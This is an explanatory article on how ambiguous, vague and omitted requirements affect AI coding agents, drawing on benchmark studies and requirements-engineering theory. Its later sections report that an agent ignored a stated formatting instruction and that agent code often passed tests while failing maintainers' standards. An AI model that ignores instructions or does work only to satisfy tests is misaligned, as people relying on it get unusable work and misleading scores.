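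Even the larger losses are much smaller than guessing would cause. If a model chose at random between two equally plausible readings, its score would halve, because the tests accept only one. DeepSeek-V3 would have dropped from 81% to about 41%, but with vague requirements it still reached about 70%, which suggests that it chose the original meaning roughly six times out of seven. In many cases, one reading was probably more natural. The models may also have recognised the exercises, since the original HumanEval tasks have been public since 2021 and the functions kept their names. They could not recognise a client's request for a new program in this way.

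However, Yang and colleagues removed examples of inputs and outputs before they rewrote the requirements. People often include an example in their requests, and one is sometimes enough to make the meaning clear. If the requirement about duplicates had included an example of [1,2,2,3,4,4,5] becoming [1,3,5], it would have had only one plausible reading.

The rewrites also made the models less consistent. Yang and colleagues compared the five programs from each model in pairs and counted how often the two gave different test results. On the HumanEval+ tasks, the rate of disagreement rose from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3, from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 6% to 22% for Qwen-2.5-Coder. This supports their recommendation to run a prompt several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Comparing programs from different models is less informative, because they disagreed in 31% of pairs even when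 the requirement was clear, and in 36% when it was not.

Asking models directly whether a requirement is ambiguous did not work well. In one set of tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged all 164 semantic rewrites as ambiguous but, judging by the published precision, it also flagged about 162 of the 164 clear originals. The other models were not much better, as about half of the requirements they flagged were clear. Some originals may have contained real, unnoticed ambiguities, but surely not nearly all of them.

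### When the missing word was the requirement

One of Orchid's vague requirements reads "Given a positive integer n, return the product of the digits." The original asked for the product of the odd digits. For 3526, the original gives 3 × 5 = 15 and the rewritten sentence gives 3 × 5 × 2 × 6 = 180. The rewritten sentence is clear but leaves out a condition. Yang and colleagues present these as two interpretations, but hardly anyone would take "the digits" to mean only the odd ones.

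This matters because vague requirements did the most damage on the HumanEval+ tasks, and an unknown share of those tasks may be like this one. If so, the damage would come from under-specification, which close reading cannot catch.

Another Orchid task asks for a function that shifts the digits of a number "in a direction" by a given amount. This requirement is also incomplete, but its wording shows that there is a direction to choose. GPT-4 noticed the gap when asked about it. Omissions like this are much easier to deal with, because the programmer can see from the text what to ask.

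### Planting smells in four games

Requirements smells include more than ambiguity. Frattini and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 206 indicators of requirements quality, from which Vogelsang and colleagues selected nine smells in three groups. The lexical smells were subjective words such as "user-friendly", optional phrases such as "if possible", and weak verbs such as "may". The syntactic smells were unclear pronouns, passive voice and negative phrases. The semantic smells were ambiguities, contradictions and mismatched numbers. A smell is not always a defect. For example, a sentence in the passive voice is clear if only one person could have performed the action.

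The researchers tested how these smells affect AI's ability to trace requirements, which means determining whether and where a program implements each one. They wrote 94 requirements for five simple games, whose code implemented 70 of them, and wrote smelly versions of 72. Then they replaced more and more of the clean requirements with smelly ones and asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to trace them. With clean requirements, the models correctly judged whether the code implemented a requirement in about 95% of cases. This accuracy fell by about one percentage point for every 10% of the requirements that became smelly, a small but statistically significant effect. The models' ability to find the relevant lines of code did not change significantly.

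Syntactic smells were the least harmful. GPT-4o still judged 98% of the requirements with them correctly, compared with 83% of those with semantic smells. But 13 of the 28 semantic smells were contradictions or mismatched numbers, so the comparison doesn't show that ambiguity by itself was worse than a syntactic problem such as a bad pronoun. Two researchers who independently decided which requirements the code implemented also had more trouble with the smelly versions. Their agreement score was 0.74 for those and 0.9 for the clean ones, where 1 is perfect.

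Misreading a sentence might do more damage when a model is writing a program than when it is tracing, which is a reading task. Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*, using 74 requirements from four of the same games. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 all the requirements for each program and a Java skeleton to complete. Each requirement had its own tests. They increased the number of smelly requirements in five steps, from none to as many as 17 of 25 in a dice game, and generated five programs at each step.

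Even when the requirements had no smells, DeepSeek-V3 implemented only 64.3% of them for the game Snake, and this fell to 52.9% with the most smells. Its score for the dice game fell from 88.0% to 77.6%. GPT-4o dropped from 72.5% to 57.5% on Scopa, an Italian card game, but its results there varied a lot between runs even without smells. Both models stayed near 90% or above throughout on Arkanoid, a brick-breaking game. GPT-4o's score for the dice game and DeepSeek-V3's for Scopa rose and fell without a clear trend. No group of smells lowered scores consistently more than the others.

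None of these declines was statistically significant after correction, but with this design no decline could have been. The researchers calculated each correlation between the number of smells and the score from just five points, one for each step. Five different scores can occur in 120 orders, and only one of them falls at every step. A two-sided test also counts the order that rises at every step, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/120, or about 0.017. DeepSeek-V3's scores for two games fell at every step and reached this value. But because the researchers tested 15 correlations, they lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033 to avoid mistaking chance variation for an effect. Villamizar and colleagues acknowledge that the study had little statistical power and warn against taking the result as proof that smells have no effect.

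The smelly requirements also mixed different kinds of defects, so it is unclear what the experiment measured. In one original requirement, the player with the most points wins. The "ambiguous" version was "After the game has ended, one player shall be the winner", which leaves out how to choose the winner. A model that has seen other dice games will probably supply the missing rule correctly, so the omission may do no harm. Elsewhere the researchers removed the exception from a rule about even numbers, so a dice count of 2 had to be tripled and also, because 2 is even, halved. The programmer has to choose between these contradictory instructions. A better experiment would test ambiguities, omissions and contradictions separately.

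### Wording compared with the size of the task

These experiments varied the wording while the task stayed the same, so they can show whether ambiguity does harm, but not how much of the difference between successful and failed requests it explains. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) approached that question in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* with 45,769 tasks from 1,553 code repositories. In each task, an agent running on Alibaba's model Qwen3-Coder-480B had to fix a problem in an existing program, given a description of the problem. It made 4.8 attempts per task on average, and it solved about half of the tasks every time and failed a third every time.

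Al-Haque and Johnson measured 54 features of each task and trained a statistical model to predict from them whether at least one attempt would succeed. Some features described the size and layout of the repository, and others described the correct fix, including how many lines it deleted and how widely it was scattered. The remaining 27 described the wording of the request, including its length, the number of pronouns per sentence and the length of chains joined by "and" or "or".

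They judged the predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen task the agent solved as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen task it did not solve. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Features | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Repository | 0.839 |
| Correct fix | 0.846 |
| Repository and correct fix | 0.861 |
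| All three | 0.863 |

Wording alone did not predict failure much better than guessing, and adding it to the other features improved the model's AUC by only 0.002. A person about to delegate a task could not use the features that describe the correct fix, because nobody has the fix in advance. The repository is known in advance, and it predicted failure nearly as well as those features.

Wording had a larger role in the predictions for tasks of middling difficulty. Al-Haque and Johnson calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. In 70.3% of the 575 tasks whose predicted chance of success was close to the average, at least one of the five largest contributions came from the wording. This was true of 26.8% of the easiest tasks and 6.8% of the hardest. This makes sense if agents fail the hardest tasks and complete the easiest ones however the request is worded.

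But a task is close to the average because its size and repository don't push the prediction far in either direction, so a small contribution from the wording is enough to reach the top five. Typically, the largest contribution from wording was only 40% as large as the largest from the other features. Wording also didn't always push the prediction towards failure. For one task, having many nouns that each pronoun could refer to made the model predict success with slightly more confidence.

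A larger limitation, which Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge, is that they measured conditions that can make a text ambiguous rather than ambiguity itself. A request full of pronouns may be clear to anyone who looks at the code. "Remove duplicate occurrences" has no pronouns or conjunctions, so it would look harmless by most of these measures, yet it can lead to two different programs. Al-Haque and Johnson suggest that nocuous ambiguity might be a better predictor, which future studies could test. Their data also come from one agent and mostly from Python programs.

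The features describe how a request is worded but not what it leaves out, so a short, grammatical request that omits the most important condition would score well. The AUC of 0.599 suggests that counting pronouns or looking for long, tangled sentences is a poor way to find the requests that will fail, but it doesn't show that the content of a prompt hardly matters.

### Which ambiguities do harm

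The loss in Orchid was typically a few points. The effect was much larger in Ji and colleagues' experiment with operations tasks, even though both experiments replaced a clear expression with an unclear one. When Ji and colleagues used phrases such as "the old one", nearly all the runs in which the agent took action were unsafe.

The two results fit together if the harm depends on what else the reader has to go on. General knowledge doesn't clarify "the old one". But most programmers who ask for a sorted list of unique elements want the answer sorted, and a model trained on their code will usually assume so. The Dutch contractor had a better resource than general knowledge, because it could ask the client in the workshops. The models in the Orchid experiment had only the text, yet their performance dropped only slightly, which suggests that the usual reading was the intended one in most cases.

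Comparing repeated runs may also fail to reveal an ambiguity when most of them follow the same reading. If nine out of ten runs take "remove duplicate occurrences" to mean keeping one copy of each number, a client who wants only the numbers that occur once will get wrong programs that agree with one another. Comparing runs reveals ambiguity best when both readings are about equally likely. A client who wants something unusual has to say so, even if her sentence seems clear to her.

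Given these results, phrases that point to a particular file, person or date are worth checking, as are limits, such as how many points are "sufficient to win". Passive voice and stray pronouns seem less urgent, since syntactic problems generally did little harm in the experiments. However, these are averages from tests on older models. The newest model in Orchid, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, did best on the ambiguous HumanEval+ tasks but lost about 10 points to semantic ambiguity on the others, so we can't assume that newer models are unaffected.

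Better wording also can't fix a missing requirement. In the cancelled Dutch project, only one of the 40 problems that de Bruijn and Dekkers analysed came from an ambiguous requirement, but five had no requirement behind them. In another 27 cases, the contractor had accepted that its program was wrong. The researchers looked more closely at 13 of those and couldn't find a requirement for nine. In those nine, the contractor had agreed with the testers about how the program should work.

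## Why do people leave requirements unstated?

Some of the problems in the cancelled Dutch project had no written requirement behind them, so somebody evidently expected something that nobody had stated. People often don't state a requirement because it seems obvious, is hard to put into words or hasn't come to mind yet. Researchers call these tacit requirements, a term that goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher.

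In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He argued that much of scientists' knowledge is skill that they acquire through practice and cannot fully explain. Similarly, people recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how, and most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright.

An unstated skill causes trouble when somebody else has to build something that depends on it. In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita, now Panasonic, began developing a home bread maker and struggled to mechanise the kneading. Ikuko Tanaka, who worked on the software, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After imitating him for a while, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The team then needed a year of trials to make a machine do the same. An interviewer who asked the baker how he kneaded might never have heard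 about the twist.

### Four questions about a piece of knowledge

"Tacit" can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which one applies. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking Tacit Knowledge for Requirements Engineering*, separate them by asking four questions about any piece of knowledge:

- *Accessible*: does the person use it when thinking or acting, whether or not she is aware of it?
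- *Expressible*: could she put it into a document?
- *Articulated*: has she done so?
- *Relevant*: does the project need it?

They call a piece of knowledge k tacit if it is accessible to a person who cannot express it. In symbols, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

tacit(k) = accessible(k) ∧ ¬expressible(k)

Suppose the clinic's receptionist books twenty minutes instead of ten for certain animals. She is usually right but can't give a rule for choosing them, so her knowledge is tacit in this strict sense. The clinic manager left out the condition about animals that have died, but she could have stated it in one sentence if anyone had asked. Gervasi and colleagues call this missing information and consider it the most common case when an analyst interviews a customer.

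More questions will usually bring out missing information, but they won't help the receptionist explain her choices. For knowledge that people can't express, Gervasi and colleagues suggest finding another medium, such as a video of the work. An analyst can also watch the work in person. *Knowns and Unknowns*, a report on new software for experts at the maritime company DNV, drew on nine interviews and over 80 hours of observation. It concludes that observation is expensive but uncovers essential information. Observation can still miss a skill if the event that calls for it doesn't happen while the analyst is there.

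The first three questions apply separately to the customer and the analyst, and relevance applies once to the whole project. Seven yes-or-no answers allow 128 combinations, most of which describe odd situations. One that does occur is what Gervasi and colleagues call "babbling", where customers explain something they don't know. The clinic's manager does this if she describes how the receptionist handles cancellations, and the remedy is to ask the receptionist.

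Whether someone can express a requirement doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. Gervasi and colleagues imagine a customer, Ann, who can't describe the colour she wants. She could take a year off to study colour measurement and then specify it exactly, but no project would wait for that, so for practical purposes she can't express it.

### What the other person doesn't know

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Gervasi and colleagues added a fourth class, unknown knowns, which is knowledge that the customer has and the analyst doesn't suspect.

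Say a woman leaves her dog with a neighbour for the weekend and writes a page of instructions:

| Class | Owner | Neighbour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Knows it and wrote it down | Knows it | The dog eats at seven and at six. |
| Known unknown | Knows it but didn't write it down | Knows that something is missing | The page mentions a tablet but doesn't say where the tablets are. |
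| Unknown known | Knows it but didn't write it down | Doesn't suspect it | The owner always shuts the kitchen door before she answers the bell, or the dog would run into the street. |
| Unknown unknown | Doesn't know it | Doesn't know it | A football club nearby will let off fireworks on Saturday night. |

The last row uses a later definition by Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, who reserve "unknown unknown" for what neither side knows. Gervasi and colleagues consider only whether the analyst is aware of the knowledge.

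More careful writing would solve the problem with the tablets, because the owner would probably notice the gap if she reread the page. If she didn't, the neighbour could ask.

Whether careful writing would bring out an unknown known depends on why the owner left it out. Gervasi and colleagues give four possible reasons. She may hide it on purpose, for example if the dog has bitten someone and she fears the neighbour will refuse to take it. She may not realise that it matters. She may be unable to describe it, such as how the dog looks just before it is sick. Or she may not realise that she knows it, as with the kitchen door, which she shuts without thinking. A more careful writer would catch some of the things whose importance she had overlooked, perhaps by going through a typical day hour by hour. For the things she can't describe or doesn't realise she knows, it would help more if the neighbour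 spent an afternoon at her house.

Rewriting the page would not reveal the fireworks. Somebody would have to look beyond what the two of them already know, for instance by checking the local paper. Interviews are a poor way to find such things, because interviewers tend to ask about what they already understand. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, cite research on this bias and warn that an interview can seem successful even when it misses important requirements. Yet when they tested an AI assistant for interviewers, before the AI wrote the questions they removed every topic the interviewer had rated as unfamiliar. That probably made the interviews easier to conduct, but it also excluded the topics the interviewers knew least about.

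### The assumption nobody wrote down

People also leave out facts about the world that they take for granted. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained why these matter in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). A requirement describes how the world should be, while a specification describes only what the program does at the points where it meets the world. On her website, Zave sums up the paper's view of requirements by writing that the environment is the only thing that matters. But a program controls very little of its environment, so it can satisfy a requirement only if certain other things are true. These are the domain assumptions. Zave and Jackson's formula connects the three:

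K, S ⊢ R

K stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that if everything in K is true and the program does everything in S, then R must hold.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler's (2023) lecture slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering*, give the example of a park that charges a dollar for entry. The requirement is that nobody gets in without paying. The specification covers a turnstile, which unlocks if the number of coins inserted is greater than the number of times it has turned. Even a perfect turnstile won't satisfy the requirement unless the park's fence is too high to jump over and too deep to burrow under.

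For example, after the family with four dogs complained, the clinic wants its reminder program to send one message for all of a household's appointments.

- **R**: Two days before a household has appointments, it learns when to come.
- **S**: Two days before any day with appointments, the program sends one text to each phone number that has an appointment on that day. The text gives the time of the earliest one.

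R is about households, but S is about phone numbers, because the program can't see households and has only the numbers on file. Three assumptions connect them:

- **K1**: Every household has one phone number on file, and no other household uses it.
- **K2**: A household with several appointments on one day comes for all of them at the earliest time.
- **K3**: People read the texts they receive.

Any household with appointments on Thursday has its own number (K1), so all the appointments under that number belong to it. On Tuesday, the program texts that number the earliest appointment time (S). Somebody reads the text (K3), and the household should come at that time (K2). R therefore holds.

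Suppose an elderly client has no mobile phone and gave the clinic the number of her daughter, who lives elsewhere and is also a client. On Thursday the daughter's cat has an appointment at ten and the mother's dog has one at four. On Tuesday the program sends one text to the daughter's number, listing only the ten o'clock appointment. The mother gets no reminder and misses her appointment.

The program did exactly what S describes, but R failed. The reasoning from K and S to R is valid, so the error must be in K, where K1 is false. A tester who compared the program with its specification would find nothing wrong. If somebody had written K1 down, the receptionist could have objected, since she had typed the same number into two records. A search of the client file for numbers listed under two addresses would also have exposed the problem. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025)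 points out that validation depends heavily on this kind of knowledge of the field.

Once the clinic knows that K1 is false, it can change the specification so that the text message lists every appointment with the client's name, try to make K1 true by asking the mother for another number, or do nothing. Godfrey and colleagues advise weighing how likely each assumption is to fail and how much harm the failure would do. Traffic lights, for example, prevent collisions only if drivers obey them. Steel walls that rose out of the road on red would make that assumption unnecessary, but no city would pay for them. The lights also need power, so where power cuts are common, it may be worth adding a battery that makes them flash red in every direction during a cut.

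If 40 pairs of households each share a phone number, and each household has three appointments a year on random days out of 250, a pair will have appointments on the same day an average of 3 × 3 / 250 = 0.036 times a year. For all 40 pairs, that makes about 1.4 times a year. A month's trial would probably not reveal the fault, and the clinic might reasonably decide to live with it. A hospital that texted test results to patients could not accept shared numbers so readily.

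### When a misunderstanding helps

An analyst can't ask about something he doesn't suspect, but a confusing remark may give him a reason to ask. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi studied this in 34 simulated interviews for *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2016). The customers were seven software engineers and 11 experts in fields such as art history, medicine and agronomy. Each brought one or more ideas for new software. Ferrari played the analyst in every interview and noted whatever seemed ambiguous. The researchers collected 232 ambiguous fragments from his notes and the recordings.

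One customer wanted a system to show where his bus was and how long he would have to wait for it. Ferrari couldn't see why anyone would need the position as well as the time, so he asked. The customer explained that he wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, because in a traffic jam he might choose another means of transport. He had not mentioned this goal before. In another interview, a customer described being fined for recycling mistakes, which conflicted with what Ferrari knew about recycling. In the customer's town, the bins stood inside apartment buildings and residents could be fined, so the two men had been working with different domain assumptions.

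A question can also expose an assumption by accident. Ferrari asked an art historian whether his pictures of paintings were in .jpg or .tiff format, and learned that many of the archives the historian used had only paper photographs.

Sometimes the customer didn't know the answer either. A physician wanted a program to help general practitioners diagnose skin symptoms, so that they would refer fewer patients to dermatologists unnecessarily. He then complained that these doctors often prescribed the wrong drugs, which was a different problem. When Ferrari pointed this out, the physician hesitated for ten seconds and decided that the main aim was to help doctors recognise when a disease might be severe.

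According to Ferrari and colleagues, 91% of the ambiguities in interviews with software engineers revealed something the customer had not said or not known, as did 96% of those in interviews with other experts. Such high figures are to be expected, because the researchers defined an ambiguity as a case where the analyst's understanding differed from what the customer meant, and clearing up such a case will nearly always reveal something. The researchers also did the judging of the interview fragments themselves, and they caution that the interviews were not a rigorous empirical study. The type of information revealed is more informative than these totals. With software engineers it was most often an unstated requirement (59%), and with the other experts it was most often a fact about their field (61%).

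The method works only when the analyst notices the problem. One customer asked for windscreen wipers with "tap control", and Ferrari assumed that the driver would tap with a hand. The customer later said that he didn't want to use his hands, and explained that he wanted to control the wipers by making tapping sounds with his voice. Without that remark, the error would have gone into the requirements. Such misunderstandings made up 1% of the ambiguities with software engineers and 7% of those with other experts, but these figures include only the misunderstandings that were discovered. An AI agent that picks a plausible meaning for "tap control" and starts work misses the same chance to learn what the customer left unsaid.

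### What practitioners report

Practitioners complain about missing requirements more than almost anything else, according to NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering"), a series of surveys of companies in many countries. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues reported the best-known round in 2017. Respondents from 228 companies in ten countries each chose up to five problems they considered most critical from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, chosen by 48%. About a fifth of all respondents also named them as a cause of project failure, roughly as many as named poor communication with the customer.

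A large share of these practitioners therefore thought that unstated requirements did serious damage, but the survey can't show how much. The answers depend on memory and on each person's idea of why a project went wrong. Companies that build software also have a reason to blame what the client failed to tell them, as the Dutch contractor blamed the client's requirements. The survey combines "incomplete" and "hidden" requirements in one item, so it doesn't separate an unfinished document from knowledge that nobody thought to mention. It also doesn't show how often successful projects had the same gaps. If nearly all projects have some, a respondent can truthfully name them as a problem in any project that fails.

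### Why nobody can state everything

Some small, self-contained tasks allow a complete specification. A sorting program must return the same items in the right order, and there is little to add unless speed or memory matters. But when a request affects people's lives or work, some of the relevant knowledge is hard to express, and some doesn't exist yet because people discover what they want only when they try the result.

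Even when people can put their knowledge into words, there is always more they could add. The clinic's list of domain assumptions could also include that the phone network works, that clients can read the language of the message and that the clinic's clock is right. Explanations also use words that may need explaining. Gervasi and colleagues interviewed two developers who had written "multiple plug-in windows" in their own notes and then understood it differently. One had in mind several plug-ins with a window each, and the other thought each plug-in would have several windows. One of the developers said that anyone who specified everything unambiguously would "run out of ink".

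Much of what people leave out is safe to leave out. A customer who orders tea in a cafeteria doesn't ask for boiling water, and nobody specifies that a car should have a steering wheel. Gervasi and colleagues point out that such shared knowledge lets people communicate without spelling everything out, and conclude that tacit knowledge is unavoidable. But it is hard to know what the other person shares, especially when the text passes through several people. Gervasi and colleagues describe a new admissions system for a British university, with one document about its goals and five about detailed scenarios. The analysts had learned from the admissions officers why the system needed to do certain things, but the detailed documents didn't make this clear, and the programmers misinterpreted some requirements and overlooked others.

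A requirement is worth stating if the chance that the builder gets it wrong, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, is greater than the effort of writing it down. By this rule, the customer in the cafeteria is right to say nothing about the water. The clinic's manager should mention dead animals even if an AI agent would allow for them nine times out of ten, because the sentence takes her a few seconds and a reminder about a dead dog would upset a grieving family. But she can apply the rule only to requirements she thinks of.

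## Do AI agents fail where requirements were left unstated?

Of the problems de Bruijn and Dekkers examined in the cancelled Dutch project, far more involved an unwritten requirement than an ambiguous one. If AI fails in the same way, leaving a condition out of a request should do more harm than wording it badly. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) compared the two defects on ten models.

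### Deleting one condition

The study used three collections of Python tasks that come with automated tests. HumanEval has 164 functions to complete, MBPP has 974 short programs with brief, informal descriptions, and LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems from programming competitions. GPT-5-mini rewrote nearly every description in three ways. The first version left out a condition, such as a limit or a sorting rule. The second kept all the conditions but used less precise words, such as "arrange" for "sort". The third had typos or damaged formatting. Each model then wrote one program per description, and the tests stayed the same.

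Deleting a condition lowered the pass rate on HumanEval by 7.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Vaguer wording lowered it by 1.3 to 12.2 points, and typos lowered it by at most 3.7. The table shows the two strongest models' original pass rates in per cent and the changes in percentage points.

| Collection | Model | Original | Condition deleted | Vaguer words | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
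| HumanEval | GPT-5-mini | 96.3 | −9.7 | −7.3 | −3.0 |
| HumanEval | Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7 | −9.7 | −6.7 | 0 |
| MBPP | GPT-5-mini | 49.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| MBPP | Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.0 | −8.9 | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5-mini | 52.5 | −4.0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

On HumanEval, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved 16 fewer tasks after the deletions. With vaguer words, GPT-5-mini solved 12 fewer and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 11 fewer, so the two kinds of change differed by only four or five tasks. MBPP is six times as large and provides clearer evidence. All ten models lost more to deletions than to vaguer words, with average losses of 7.9 and 2.4 points.

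The comparison may understate the harm of vague wording, though. In one HumanEval task, the function must insert a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. The vague version changes this to putting a value between neighbouring entries of a sequence, which any programmer would understand the same way. Rewrites like this make a text less precise without giving it a second meaning. Ji and colleagues' ambiguous phrases did much more damage than any deletion here.

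Deletions hardly mattered on LiveCodeBench, where pass rates for nine of the ten models changed by two points or less. Akli and colleagues attribute this to the sample inputs and outputs in the problem descriptions. One problem calls a list of distinct positive whole numbers "k-avoiding" if no two of them add up to k, and asks for the smallest possible sum of such a list with n numbers. The shortened version leaves out both "distinct" and "positive". Taken literally, it has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as low as one likes. A programmer who assumed positive numbers but allowed repeats would choose five ones for n = 5 and k = 4, for a sum of 5. But the description still included an example with 18 (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6) as the correct answer for that case. A model can recover both missing words by checking its solution against the example.

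This explanation is plausible, but Akli and colleagues did not test it by removing the examples. HumanEval descriptions often include examples too, and the models still lost about ten points there. Weak models also had little to lose on LiveCodeBench, since CodeLlama-7B solved only 8.1% of the problems even with the full text. GPT-5-mini solved half of them and lost 4.0 points, about 8% of the problems it had solved, which is close to its 10% loss on HumanEval. Some of the deletions were also artificial. Another model, used as a judge, classified only 61% of the shortened LiveCodeBench descriptions as something a real person would write.

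Less detailed descriptions sometimes even help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identifies 47 LiveCodeBench problems that models solved more often after the description became vaguer (33 problems) or lost a condition (14). For those 14, models went from failing to passing 3.56 times as often as they went from passing to failing. The researchers picked the problems because the results improved, so the ratio was bound to be high and is weak evidence about the other thousand or so problems in the collection. Still, the improvements suggest that some of the text in a detailed description can mislead a model.

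### A missing condition leaves no trace

Close reading doesn't help much in finding a deleted condition, as with the clinic's dead animals. A request to sort a table by the sums of its rows is still grammatical and looks finished without "in ascending order".

Akli and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to label descriptions as complete, vague, missing a condition or damaged by typos. GPT-5-mini was right 46% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 51%, compared with about 25% for guessing. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task alone reached 81%. When it erred, it mostly confused complete descriptions with those missing a condition, because deleting a condition leaves no "positive textual trace".

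The trained model also flagged 83 of 456 original descriptions as incomplete. Three researchers read the 33 of these that came from MBPP and agreed that 24 were incomplete. One says only "Filter a dictionary based on values", without saying which values to keep. Akli and colleagues report that nearly all the flagged descriptions led to wrong programs, but they counted a description as failing if any of the ten models failed. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests for 18 of the 33, or 55%, close to its 53% on MBPP as a whole. It may have guessed the intended conditions or seen the exercises in training.

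People overlook gaps too. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) is a benchmark of research ideas written up for someone else to implement. Researchers with machine learning experience examined 100 descriptions for it and located defects much better than the models did, but they still found only 52% of the defects in real descriptions and 65% in artificial ones. They only looked for gaps, so the study doesn't show how well they would have built from an incomplete description.

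As with ambiguous requests, repeated runs may all settle on the same wrong interpretation, a risk that *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) calls "semantic collapse". The resulting program will often run without errors. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) tested ambiguous, contradictory and incomplete versions of HumanEval and MBPP tasks, and 60 to 90% of the programs that compiled did the wrong thing.

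### Could a person have guessed it?

When deleting a detail from a request lowers the pass rate, the model may have missed something any programmer would have understood, or the remaining text may not contain enough information for anyone. Most people would sort numbers in ascending order unless the request said otherwise. But if someone deletes "24 hours" from the clinic's rule about cancellation fees, neither a programmer nor a model can infer the missing number.

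Akli and colleagues did not have people write programs from the shortened descriptions, so their experiment can't separate the two cases. Suppose programmers who could not ask questions lost eight points on the same tasks, and a model lost ten. Only two of those ten points would reflect a weakness of AI. The result is bad for the clinic's manager either way, but the difference matters when she decides what to do about it, because a better model can help only where it is possible to guess the missing condition.

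*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) gives an indirect idea of how often that is. The researchers measured how well models met individual requirements with and without those requirements in the prompt. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. But on average, models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements at least 98% of the time. For 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt reached that 98% rate without the requirement being stated.

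About two thirds of these requirements were therefore possible to guess, but a typical model guessed fewer. More capable models did better, though o3-mini, a reasoning model, guessed only 44.7%. The guesses also changed from one prompt to another. If someone leaves out a condition because the AI has always met it, rewording another part of the prompt could make the AI stop meeting it.

### What a project expects of every change

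In an established software project, some requirements apply to every change, such as writing tests for new code, updating the documentation and following the project's formatting rules, so nobody repeats them in each request. METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows how an agent dealt with such requirements. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three tasks came from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python, and the rest from stdlib, a JavaScript library. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average.

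The agent's code passed the tests written by those developers in 38% of attempts. Reviewers at METR then looked at one attempt for each of 15 tasks and judged that the project could accept none of them as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and their faults were mostly the kind that such tests don't detect. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other problems with code quality. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four acceptable.

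At least one of these requirements was stated. The prompt told the agent to run any formatting checks the project had, so the formatting problems look more like the ignored instructions that Tang and colleagues found in chat logs. The prompt did not mention documentation. It told the agent to test its solution and include any scripts it had used for that, but did not ask for tests that met the project's standard. The agent could have looked up what each project expected, because both have good documentation and public discussions, and the prompt told it to search the code for context.

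Fifteen attempts by one model are a small sample, and the reviewers did not work on the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on both points. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project.) Four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The solutions came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also received 47 human-written solutions that the projects had previously accepted, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each solution.

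The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions, even though the projects had once accepted them all. The maintainers were reviewing old problems without the usual automated checks, and different reviewers want different things, so even a very detailed request could not have guaranteed acceptance. METR used 68% as the baseline, and after this adjustment about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests were still not good enough to merge.

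Some of these broke other code or did not solve the problem. Others solved it but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half the time was about 50 minutes when judged by the benchmark's tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These times are rough because few of the benchmark's problems take long enough for a precise estimate.

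The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor normally revises a change after the reviewer comments on it. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the standards, and thinks better prompts might solve many of the problems with code quality. If so, at least some of those problems arose because the prompts left out instructions. Models released since September 2025 may also do better without those instructions.

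### Tests for things nobody requested

METR's studies show that a program can pass its tests and still miss requirements. An agent can also do what the request says and fail because the tests check for something else. Benchmark scores can therefore misstate how often agents fail.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

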